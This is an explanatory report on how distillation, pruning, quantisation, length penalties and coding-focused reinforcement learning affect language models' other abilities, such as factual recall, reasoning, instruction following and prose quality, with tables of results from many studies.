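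The student could already count letters a little, so the researchers also tested a completely new ability: predicting the outputs of a small random neural network. A teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn this. It explained 92% of the variation in the outputs, while a simple linear formula explained 27%. Its student explained 38% when trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text, but none when trained on the text alone.

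These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, whose fresh students did not share the teacher's starting weights. If much Korean had passed through the teacher's outputs anyway, those students would have relearned it faster. Filtering the data by topic gives a developer less protection when the student is a copy of the teacher's base model, because the student may also inherit abilities the data is not about.

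### What specialising costs a pretrained student

Most developers start with a pretrained student because it learns faster than one with random weights. Fu and colleagues wanted small models that could solve mathematics problems in several steps. Their teacher, a version of GPT-3.5, wrote 40 solutions to each of about 7,000 school problems, and they kept the 130,000 solutions that reached the right answer. They then trained four sizes of FlanT5, a general model from Google, on these solutions. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after this training. The general test is BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The model either answers at once or reasons first.

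| Weights | School mathematics | General, answer only | General, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3.0% → 13.4% | 24.2% → 3.1% | 25.9% → 0.1% |
| 760 million | 6.9% → 20.2% | 30.3% → 6.5% | 30.9% → 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 13.5% → 22.4% | 39.9% → 3.2% | 35.8% → 0.0% |
| 11 billion | 16.1% → 27.1% | 47.4% → 19.6% | 41.8% → 0.0% |

Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to a small model's limited capacity, which they say training can move from general tasks to a single one. This is very close to the argument for specialisation. The losses are large, but their timing does not fit this explanation well. The general reasoning score had collapsed by the first checkpoint, while the mathematics score was still rising gradually long afterwards. If the new ability had been displacing the old one, the two scores should have changed at similar rates. A score of zero is also suspicious, because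 many of the general tasks are multiple-choice and a model that guessed would get some right. The models had probably stopped giving answers in a form that the test accepted. Nobody tried to restore the lost abilities, so the experiment cannot show how much was erased.

Two years later, a much larger student model lost far less. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 long solutions to mathematics and programming problems, generated by either DeepSeek R1 or QwQ, both reasoning models.

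| Model | Competition mathematics | General knowledge | Following instructions | School mathematics in several languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | 16.7% | 74.1% | 78.7% | 42.3% |
| Trained on R1's solutions | 56.7% | 73.0% | 77.8% | 33.7% |
| Trained on QwQ's solutions | 33.3% | 78.4% | 75.8% | 33.0% |
| QwQ itself | 33.3% | 71.2% | 42.5% | 19.1% |

QwQ is bad at following instructions, but its student followed them almost as well as it had before distillation. The training data contained only QwQ's work on mathematics and code, so the student had little chance to pick up this weakness. The clearest loss was in languages other than English. But the student's score there before distillation, 42.3%, is oddly low for a model that solves 84.8% of a harder set of problems in English, so the test may partly measure answer format.

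These students may already have had much of the ability they appeared to gain. In a smaller experiment with QwQ's solutions, the average score on four mathematics tests rose from 56.7% to 66.3%. It still reached 63.1% when every solution in the training data ended in a wrong answer, but shuffling the steps removed the gain. The student seems to have learned a way of working through problems and applied it to mathematics it knew from pretraining. However, *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports that a student which took only a style of reasoning from its teacher made little progress on questions it had almost never solved before, while a student that also received new knowledge improved on those too.

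Other evaluations of distilled reasoning models found worse results. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), a version of Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 was worse at recalling facts than a reasoning model of the same family, and on some tests worse than the plain pretrained model. *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the same distilled model scored 50.8% on a formal logic task, compared with 69.9% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. But DeepSeek built the distilled model from the plain pretrained version, so it never received the training that made the Instruct model an assistant, and this second gap doesn't measure forgetting.

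*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that training for reasoning, by SFT or RL, often made models worse at following instructions while solving mathematics problems. Li, Cao and colleagues may have avoided most of this by training on far fewer examples than the roughly 800,000 used for DeepSeek's distilled models. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because in their own experiments with QwQ's solutions, training on 7,000 examples lowered the instruction-following score further (to 70.6%) than training on 17,000 did.

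The student's earlier training also seems to matter. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) describes two students with 8 billion weights, both trained on solutions from a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. A Llama student improved on several coding tests, while Qwen3-8B lost some of its existing abilities. The paper suggests that Qwen3-8B had already been trained much more thoroughly, and that the unfamiliar solutions disrupted what it had learned. Larger students may also lose less, since *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that distillation on a narrow logic puzzle slightly lowered the mathematics score of a model with 8 billion weights but not that of one with 32 billion.

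### Using the old model as a teacher

A developer who has caused forgetting can also use distillation to repair it, with a saved copy of the model as the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities determine a reward for each token:

reward = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 80%, the reward is about +0.5. Because this method rewards each token, while ordinary RL gives one reward for a whole answer, it provides far more information for each answer the student writes. Companies also use this method to merge several specialist models into one.

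Thinking Machines Lab tested the repair in October 2025. It wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, so it trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the documents alone and another on the documents mixed with 30% ordinary chat. Qwen3-8B itself generated the chat answers, which makes the mixing a form of replay. The lab then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the second copy, using chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

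| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points lost in the mixed training. The lab reports no such repair for the model that fell to 45%, which would have been a harder test. As with other repairs that rely on the original model, the recovery doesn't show whether the student still had the ability before distillation.

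Keeping the teacher fixed appears to matter. When the lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers, which should have taught it nothing new, its instruction-following score still fell at every practical step size. The lab attributes this to each batch being a small sample that differs slightly from the model's real probabilities. Each update therefore changes the model a little, until the answers it wrote at the start are no longer on-policy, meaning they no longer match what it would now write. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this by having the model write new answers before each pass. In on-policy distillation, the student's answers are always new, and training towards a fixed teacher corrects the student when it drifts.

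On-policy distillation only corrects what the student writes, so it cannot reward a token that the student never produces. Thinking Machines Lab therefore recommends ordinary fine-tuning for adding new knowledge and on-policy distillation for behaviour. Yet in its experiment, the student's score on questions about the company's documents also rose from 36% to 41% during distillation, although the training included none of those documents. The teacher scored only 18% on the same questions, so it is unlikely to have supplied the answers. The student had probably already learned them from the documents but could not give them until it recovered its ability to follow instructions.

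## What does pressure to run cheaply take away?

Ordinary training does not optimise for running cost, so pressure to reduce that cost can remove an ability only through a developer's decisions about the model's size, precision or answer length.

### The cost of an idle ability

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, and each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with N weights therefore needs about 2N operations per token, apart from the extra work of referring back to a long text. With 8 billion weights, it needs about 16 billion operations, whether the next token belongs to a Python function or to an answer about Trajan. If training erased an ability that Python doesn't need, such as recalling Roman history, without making the model smaller, each token of Python would still take about 16 billion operations.

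The number of operations for a whole answer is roughly

2 × weights used per token × number of tokens

The computer also has to hold every weight in memory. At 16 bits each, 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes. At 4 bits each, they take up 4 gigabytes. Developers can therefore save money by using a smaller model, fewer experts, fewer bits per weight or shorter answers. They rarely make these cuts with a particular ability in mind, so they have to test which abilities get worse.

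### The cognitive core

In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described a race to build a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion weights that would give up as much encyclopaedic knowledge as possible in return for capability. It could run on a phone and look facts up when needed. Goedecke gives an example of the attraction in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* A model that sorts someone's emails has to multiply through the weights that store the order of the kings of England, even though a search could supply a summary with far less computation if an email mentioned them. *The Lottery LLM Hypothesis, Rethinking What Abilities Should LLM Compression Preserve?* (2025) puts a similar idea more formally, proposing that a smaller model can match a larger one with the help of a procedure that breaks problems into parts.

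Goedecke doubts that the most useful models will ever be like this. People learn to reason from concrete examples, and in a language model those examples may be "load-bearing", so removing them would also remove the technique they taught. Good reasoning may also depend on broad abstractions that do not fit in a small model. Goedecke is challenging the premise that the unwanted ability shares no machinery with the task. If the objection is right, a model that loses its facts should also reason worse.

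### Recalling facts and reading them

An early test supported the idea that shrinking a model can affect its recall of facts differently from its other abilities. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned four models with 13 to 33 billion weights. For each task, they looked for the largest share of weights they could delete before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

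| Task | Share of weights deleted |
|---|---|
| Answering trivia questions from memory | 30% |
| Answering web users' questions from memory | 40% |
| Answering trivia questions with a relevant passage | 50% |
| Answering search questions with a relevant passage | 60% |
| Answering from a passage that contradicts the facts | 70% |
| Working out a rule from 32 examples | 60% to 70% |

Knowing facts could not help in the last two tasks, because the contradictory passages contained made-up answers and the rules sorted random sets of four numbers into groups.

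The same pattern appeared in models that had been small from the start. On questions answered from memory, a model with 13 billion weights was more than 5% less accurate than one with 30 billion. When the prompt included a relevant passage, even a model with 6.7 billion weights lost no more than 5%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model needs more weights to store more facts, whereas one small set of weights may be able to learn from any examples in a prompt.

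These results are encouraging for a model that looks things up. But finding an answer in a passage is much easier than solving a hard problem, so they are little evidence of whether a model would keep its ability to reason.

### Removing what a model has memorised

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested reasoning more directly. They split a model's weight matrices into components and estimated how sharply the loss would rise, averaged over a large sample of text, if each component changed. This sharpness is called curvature, and their estimate for a component was

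curvature ≈ average squared input signal × average squared slope at its output

A component that serves only one memorised passage matters a lot for that passage but hardly at all for other texts. Suppose its curvature is 100 on one text in 10,000 and zero on the rest, so its average is 0.01. A component with a curvature of 1 on half of all texts and zero on the rest has an average of 0.5. Deleting the components with the lowest averages should therefore remove memorised passages and keep the components the model uses for many texts.

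The researchers did this in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B. The table shows how much of its original score the model kept on each kind of task.

| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Answering questions with a source | 93% to 99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3% to 16% |

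The model lost the most accuracy on rare kinds of fact. Its accuracy at naming the head of a company fell by 78%, while its accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed.

The losses in mathematics came at least partly from arithmetic. In one school problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before until the final sum, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. It is unclear whether the model had memorised its sums or computed them with precise mechanisms that it rarely uses for other text. Losing arithmetic may not matter much for a cognitive core, since a calculator can do it.

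A model can evidently still reason logically after losing a substantial number of facts. But this model learned to reason while it still had the facts, so the experiment does not show that a model could learn to reason without them. It also does not show that the edit erased the memorised text, which Merullo and colleagues warn may return after further training. The edit did not reduce the computation needed to run the model, because the matrices stayed the same size.

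### A small model that reasons well

The best evidence that strong reasoning fits in a small model is VibeThinker-3B, from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. Xu, Liu and colleagues (*VibeThinker-3B*, 2026) started with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a pretrained model with 3 billion weights. They trained it first on stronger models' solutions to mathematics, code and science problems, then with RL. The table compares its scores with those of other models, including two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The mathematics test is the 2026 AIME competition, the programming test is LiveCodeBench, and the science test is GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

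| Model | Weights | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 90.2 | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 93.2 | 81.9 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

VibeThinker-3B did slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro in mathematics but scored almost 22 points lower in science. Xu and colleagues explain this with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They propose that reasoning about problems with checkable answers consists of reusable skills, such as searching, checking and correcting errors, which compress into a small core, and that broad knowledge needs room for each separate fact and concept.

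The science scores only weakly support the claim about knowledge. Qwen3.5-4B is only a third larger than VibeThinker-3B but scored 6 points higher, while gpt-oss-20b is almost seven times as large and scored only 1.3 points higher. Training must therefore account for some of the differences. GPQA also tests reasoning, not just recall. Xu and colleagues do not report how the original Qwen model scored on it, so the gap could include knowledge that VibeThinker-3B never learned as well as knowledge it lost during later training.

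*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measured recall more directly, with 1,400 questions on facts that a model can't work out, such as the year a little-known museum opened. Across 93 open models of 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation. Some of this relationship comes from how Li chose the questions, dropping those that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong.

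Better training has evidently raised small models' scores on standard benchmarks without getting them to store many more obscure facts. Goedecke points out that a Gemma model with 3 billion weights scores about 65% on MMLU, while GPT-3, which was 58 times larger, scored about 44%. If small models had improved as quickly at recalling obscure facts as they have on standard benchmarks, scores on Li's questions should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month for models of a given size. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

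In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted factual recall better than the number used for each token. Storing facts in seldom-used experts therefore saves computation but not memory, so it doesn't help on a phone, where memory is the limit.

VibeThinker-3B makes the idea of a cognitive core more plausible, but it does not resolve Goedecke's objection. The model developed its reasoning after pretraining, with solutions from larger models to learn from. The concrete examples may have been necessary for learning, even if a small model can do without many of them afterwards.

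### Why compression studies disagree

Compression can damage reasoning more than recall. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) pruned half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with a common method called Wanda. The model kept 84% of its original score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. We would expect the opposite if facts take up room and reasoning compresses well.

Part of the difference comes from guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the model's score fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. It kept 66% of its score but only 43% of its advantage over guessing. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model has to write its own answer, so guessing adds almost nothing to the score. That score fell from 76.8% to 19.5%, or 25% of the original. The model still lost more in mathematics, but accounting for guessing shrinks the gap between the two tests by more than half.

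Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, applied this correction to earlier studies. Nine of the 13 published rankings they could recalculate weakened, disappeared or reversed after they corrected for guessing or compared tasks in the same answer format.

They also ran their own experiments on eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They damaged each one in seven ways, four of them random and three of them standard compression methods, then tested it on 16 tasks with short answers. The share of ability left on a task was roughly

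e^(−n × h)

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task in a given answer format. Tasks failed in much the same order however the researchers damaged a model. Random damage could therefore predict which abilities compression would remove first.

Three things made an answer fragile. The first was a small gap between the probabilities the intact model gave to the right answer and to the most probable wrong one. The second was rarity, since rare answers were lost sooner than common ones, as in the experiment by Merullo and colleagues. The third was format. Answers were more fragile when the model had to write them instead of choosing from a list, and more fragile still when it had to follow a template. Under compression, n was typically 1.4 times as high for a plain written answer as for a choice from a list, 2.1 times as high for an answer in JSON (a data format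 that programs can read), and 6.5 times as high for an answer written twice. Damage that leaves 90% of the ability to choose from a list would therefore leave about 86%, 80% and 50% of the ability to answer in these three formats.

Whether a task tests facts or reasoning doesn't fully predict how well it survives compression. The capitals of well-known countries were among the last facts to be lost, while the general knowledge questions in MMLU were more fragile than the average task. Addition became more fragile with each extra number in the sum. As compression increases, a model would probably lose facts about Hadrian later than facts about an emperor whose name rarely appears in its training data.

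Many of the failures also left the model's knowledge intact. In 69% of the cases where a damaged model failed to write an answer twice, it could still give that answer once. The template had suppressed the answer in these cases, and a tester who used only that template might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu and Semenova, 2026) reached a different conclusion about rare facts. Across three models and 11 compression methods, models kept a smaller share of their common knowledge than of their rare knowledge. Wang and Bagci attribute this result to the study grouping facts by how popular the subject was, when what matters is how frequent the answer is, and to its including facts that the original model didn't know. Including those facts could make a large difference. If a model answers 10 of 100 obscure questions correctly, but five of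 those answers are lucky guesses, it could lose all its real knowledge and still appear to keep half.

For a cognitive core, the important exception is long answers. Wang and Bagci tested four models on step-by-step reasoning, code, following instructions and calling software functions. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of model and task kept their rank, and reasoning became more fragile under pruning. One likely reason is that small errors add up. A 20-step solution is right about 82% of the time if each step is right 99% of the time, but only about 36% of the time if each step is right 95% of the time.

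*A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) gives an extreme example from tiny models that do little except solve puzzles. Pruning one of them by 25% lowered the share of maze squares it got right from 99.5% to 86.4%, and the share of mazes it solved completely from 86.8% to zero. These models have no encyclopaedic knowledge to lose first, so pruning damages their reasoning.

### Fewer bits per weight

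Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1. With 4 bits there are 16 possible values, about 0.13 apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most 0.07. With 3 bits there are eight values and a weight can move by up to 0.14, and with 2 bits there are four and it can move by up to 0.33. Practical methods reduce the error by choosing a separate range for each small group of weights. One of them, GPTQ, also compensates for earlier rounding errors by adjusting the weights it has not yet rounded.

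Quantising a model to 4 bits usually does little damage compared with how much it shrinks the model. Benazir and colleagues found that 4-bit quantisation shrank Qwen3-30B-A3B by 69.5% and raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.7%. Deleting 19% of its experts raised perplexity by 28.5%. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports some loss of ability at 4 bits and a significant loss at 3 bits.

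However, the loss at 4 bits is uneven. The table shows how much of its original performance Llama-3.1-8B kept with GPTQ and another method, AWQ, in experiments by von Rad and colleagues.

| Ability | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Languages and cultural understanding | 90.1% | 96.5% |
| Following instructions | 89.4% | 100.0% |
| Reasoning | 81.2% | 87.4% |

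The MMLU score hardly moved, so guessing can't explain the difference between knowledge and reasoning here. The largest loss was on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where GPTQ lowered the score from 30.2% to 19.8%. On the easier school problems, the score fell only from 76.8% to 71.6%. At this level of precision, hard reasoning seems to be more at risk than common knowledge, so quantising a general model may be a poor way to get a cognitive core.

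*The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) also found that quantisation most harmed tasks that require several steps of symbolic work. In languages other than English, the harm depended on the kind of test. Qwen 3.5 4B lost only 1% on reasoning questions originally written in Swahili, but far more on translated ones. The paper infers that quantisation leaves the model's knowledge of these languages intact but damages the connections between that knowledge and the model's mostly English reasoning. That would be suppression, although a difference between two tests is indirect evidence for it.

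Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, tried to repair the damage. At 3 bits per weight, the perplexity of models with fewer than 4 billion weights rose two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Thomas added a small correction for each language, equal to 0.12% of the model's weights and trained in under 20 minutes. In languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, this recovered 70% to 83% of the lost performance in predicting text, but the corrections recovered only 17% to 28% of the lost accuracy on general knowledge questions. Much of what the models needed to predict text must have survived, because such a small correction could hardly have taught them a language from scratch. The knowledge that the corrections did not recover may have been erased, or it may have needed a larger correction.

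A model's fluency can hide this kind of loss. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), heavily quantised small models still write rare words that they can no longer define. Wu and Semenova found that compressed models often remained confident when they wrongly answered questions they had got right before compression.

### Shorter answers

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, so developers also save money by training them to write less. Unlike the other savings, this one can enter the training objective itself. Xu and colleagues added it to the RL for VibeThinker-3B once the model was already accurate. Each correct answer received

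reward = 1 + 0.2 × (*s* − average *s*) / (largest difference from the average)

where *s* is 1 divided by the answer's length, and the average covers the correct answers to the same problem. If one correct answer takes 1,000 tokens and another takes 4,000, their rewards are 1.2 and 0.8. A wrong answer still earns 0, so the model never gains by giving up accuracy for brevity.

Like any penalty on length, this reward discourages habits that the training problems don't require. For example, if every training problem has an answer, RL could make the model less likely to check whether a question has one.

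Tests outside the training subject give mixed results. *Leash* (2025) trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model to keep its reasoning within a token limit, then tested it on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, the model's average score rose by 1.3 points and its answers became 16.9% shorter. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, its answers became about 29% shorter, but accuracy fell slightly.

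In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at abilities further from mathematics. They compared several ways of shortening Qwen3-8B's reasoning, including adding "Be concise." to the prompt, using RL to control length (L1), and their own training method, whose objective also covered trustworthiness. Each column gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Refusing harmful requests | Recognising unanswerable questions | Questions in 29 languages |
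|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8 | 75.8 | 65.9 |
| L1 | 58.8 | 79.0 | 68.2 |
| Prompt only | 63.0 | 73.4 | 69.0 |
| Their method | 65.0 | 75.0 | 65.6 |

L1 lowered the model's refusals of harmful requests by 10 points but improved its other two scores. Prompting the model to reason briefly lowered refusals by 5.8 points without changing any weights, so a model can refuse less often while still being able to refuse. Some of the drop under L1 may also come from brief reasoning rather than a lost ability.

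In a model with 1.5 billion weights, L1 training hardly affected refusals but reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the model recognised from 51.0% to 34.6%. Asking the same model to be concise reduced it only to 48.8%, so brevity alone does not explain the larger drop. Zeng and colleagues did not compare L1 with the same RL without length control, so the extra loss could be ordinary forgetting.

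Too tight a limit on answer length can also damage the reasoning it is meant to shorten. When, early in RL, Xu and colleagues cut off long answers, VibeThinker-3B became worse at long reasoning and did not fully recover after they raised the limit. They therefore allowed 64,000 tokens from the start and rewarded shorter answers only later.

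## What happens to other abilities when AI companies train for coding and reasoning?

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is the clearest admitted case of a commercial model getting worse at one thing while its developer concentrated on another. At a meeting with developers in January 2026, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was asked about complaints that the model's prose was unwieldy and harder to read than that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He added that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another." OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering.

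There are at least three possible explanations. Training on code may have erased part of the model's ability to write. That ability may instead be suppressed, so that the model can still write well but has a worse default style. Or OpenAI may have improved coding and reasoning while doing little for prose, so that GPT-5.2 never learned to write as pleasantly as GPT-4.5.

Altman's account fits neglect best. The "limited bandwidth" he mentioned seems to be OpenAI's, and a company can run short of researchers and good examples of prose even when the model has room for both skills. Unless OpenAI built GPT-5.2 from GPT-4.5's weights, GPT-5.2 never had GPT-4.5's way of writing to forget. Altman also promised that later models would write better than GPT-4.5 and said that even models focused on coding should write well, which suggests that OpenAI does not regard the trade-off as permanent.

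Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, cites a review by the blogger Mehul Gupta, who found a flatter tone, worse translation and a tendency to lose earlier details in long documents. A change of default style could explain the tone, but it doesn't explain the other two well. One person's review is also weak evidence. A better test would give GPT-5.2 several passages of good prose to imitate and ask readers to compare the results with GPT-4.5's, without knowing which model wrote which. If the readers had no preference, that would show GPT-5.2 had kept the ability to write as well as GPT-4.5.

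### Measuring the quality of prose

The complaint continued after GPT-5.2. In November 2026 Jared Friedman of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, wrote that language models had got worse at writing as they got better at coding and mathematics. He called the problem structural, arguing that the rewards that make models good at code also flatten their style. *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026) quotes this from an advertisement seeking companies to fund, and the advertisement contains no measurements. The article also cites a test in which the company Parse gave 1,500 prompts to four ChatGPT models and found that newer ones used "I'd" much more often. That is a change in default style, and it doesn't show whether the models can write differently when asked.

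The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives test scores for six models in both fixing real software and creative writing. The creative writing scores come from a set of prompts in Arena-Hard, with another model judging the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score for software (77.2) and the worst for creative writing (76.7), which fits Friedman's claim. But Gemini 3 Pro came second for software, with 76.2, and first for creative writing, with 93.6.

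Comparing two models that share a pretrained base is more informative. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from the same pretrained model as NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano and trained it heavily on mathematics and code. Their model scored higher than Nano on both the programming test LiveCodeBench (87.2 against 68.3) and a creative writing test marked by another model (78.7 against 63.2). Training a model for code therefore doesn't have to make its prose worse, at least by that measure. However, their training also included a stage that used a model's scores to reward good writing. The model marking the test may favour the same kind of writing as the one used in training, and miss what human readers dislike.

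### Rewards and uneven progress

Andrej Karpathy explains uneven progress by saying that RL works best where a computer can check the answer. A computer can run tests on a program, but no such test exists for an essay. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports his contrast between OpenAI's free voice mode, which fumbles simple questions, and its paid coding agent, which can spend an hour reorganising a large body of code. The contrast shows how a wide gap can open between two abilities without either getting worse. It doesn't show that training on code damaged any ability, because these are different products.

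A checkable reward can also cause a real decline if it ignores quality. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained models to follow exact instructions, such as writing a summary in under 300 words. A simple program checked the word count, so a badly written summary earned as much as a good one. In early experiments, this lowered the models' scores on general chat. The researchers therefore changed the reward for one group of models to

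reward = 1 + sigmoid(*q*) if the answer follows the instructions, and 0 otherwise

where *q* is the answer's quality compared with other answers to the same prompt, as judged by a separate model and measured in standard deviations. The sigmoid function turns *q* into a number between 0 and 1. A summary of the right length earns about 1.88 if its quality is two standard deviations above average and 1.12 if it is two below. This reduced the damage to chat quality but did not remove it.

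### Breadth in models trained for code

GPT-6 models are strong at coding and can also design proteins, which is evidence that training on code does not severely narrow a model. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), a version called GPT-6 Astra led on three of four coding tests. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described how the same general-purpose family had designed new proteins, a task usually given to specialised biology models.

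In one experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote code to generate the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. A specialised model proposed the chemical sequences, and others helped choose which candidates to make. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), 35 of 322 candidates attached to their targets. In computer tests on 30 design problems, 43.7% of a newer internal model's designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for the specialist RFdiffusion. Other general models show similar breadth. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude models beat specialised protein language models at predicting the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins.

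General models are still far worse than the specialist model ESMFold2 at predicting a protein's complete structure, but they are improving. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 averaged 0.16, GPT-6.2 averaged 0.26 and the internal model averaged 0.38, while ESMFold2 averaged 0.93, according to HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026). Coding also improved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 in Cognition's table.

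OpenAI's comparison suggests that better coding and broader science can go together, but it is weak evidence about whether models keep their other abilities when trained to code. Testing that requires comparing the same model before and after its coding training, and OpenAI compared different models. The newer models may also have been taught more biology, since OpenAI has not disclosed what biology data it used. Protein design may also be related to coding, because GPT-6.2 designed the shapes by writing programs.

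Xiaomi's experiment is a closer test of whether a model keeps its other abilities. Xiaomi trained one model with RL on about 120,000 coding environments, in which the model edited files and ran commands, and tracked its scores on other tasks during training. The model also improved in mathematics, general reasoning and other work with software tools. These tasks resemble coding, though, so the result provides little evidence about unrelated abilities, such as writing recipes or poems.

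SWE-2 is a case of much narrower training. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, started with Kimi K3, a general model with 2.8 trillion weights that had already had extensive RL on coding. More RL raised its scores by 4.5 to 5.8 points on each of four coding tests. The reward for an attempt was

reward = S − λC

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ depends on how much effort the user wants the model to make. If λ were 0.1 per dollar, a solution that cost $1 would earn 0.9 and one that cost $3 would earn 0.7.

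This is almost what Drexler meant by cost-sensitive optimisation, but the penalty applies to the steps the model takes, not to knowledge it leaves unused. It should therefore discourage needless exploration, and SWE-2 at medium effort averaged 53 steps per task, compared with 127 for Cognition's previous model.

All four tests in Cognition's results table involve code or a computer terminal. They show what SWE-2 gained over Kimi K3, but not whether SWE-2 became worse at translation, history or prose. To find out, someone would have to give both models the same non-coding tests.

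### Mixing data and merging specialists

Companies have several ways to prevent losses in other abilities. In an early example, OpenAI mixed pretraining data into the RL when it trained InstructGPT (2022) to follow instructions, which is a form of replay. Mixing in general or pretraining data is still a common remedy, according to *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026).

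Another approach is to train separate copies of a model as specialists and then combine their skills in one model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes using large amounts of RL to train specialists in six domains, including mathematics, programming and web search, from the same pretrained model. The specialists generated training examples for a single final model, which performed only slightly worse than each specialist in its own domain, and further RL closed the gap. DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent work and human preferences in one RL stage because training on them in sequence often causes forgetting. It also made an experimental variant, Speciale, trained only on reasoning data.

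For its next model, DeepSeek replaced the mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation, using the specialists as teachers (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) puts the number of teachers at more than ten. Solar Open 2, another recent model, had twelve teachers, and each prompt went to only one of them. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes each specialist as "neither balanced nor deployable alone".

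That description suggests that specialising does weaken a model's other abilities. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) found something similar in models that handle images as well as text, where each specialist led in its own domain and trailed the others elsewhere. But a specialist can trail without having lost any ability, because the others had more training in those domains. The two strongest specialists overall had both received supervised fine-tuning on several domains before their narrow RL.

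Merging doesn't always preserve every ability. Xiaomi's report describes a "see-saw" effect, where improving one skill makes others worse, and presents distillation from several teachers as the solution. The table gives some of its results.

| Test | Before merging | Best teacher | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
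| Finding information online (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
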